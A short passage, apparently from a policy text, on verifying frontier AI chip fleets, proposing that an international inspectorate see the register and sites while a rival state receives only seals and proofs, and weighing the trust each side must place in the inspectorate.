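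The parties can reduce the conflict by giving different information to different people. An international inspectorate could see the register and the sites, while the rival state received only the seals and the proofs. The rival would have to trust the inspectorate not to overlook missing chips, and the developer would have to trust it not to pass on the register. The fleet's size may not need that much protection, since outside researchers have already traced most frontier chips to their owners.
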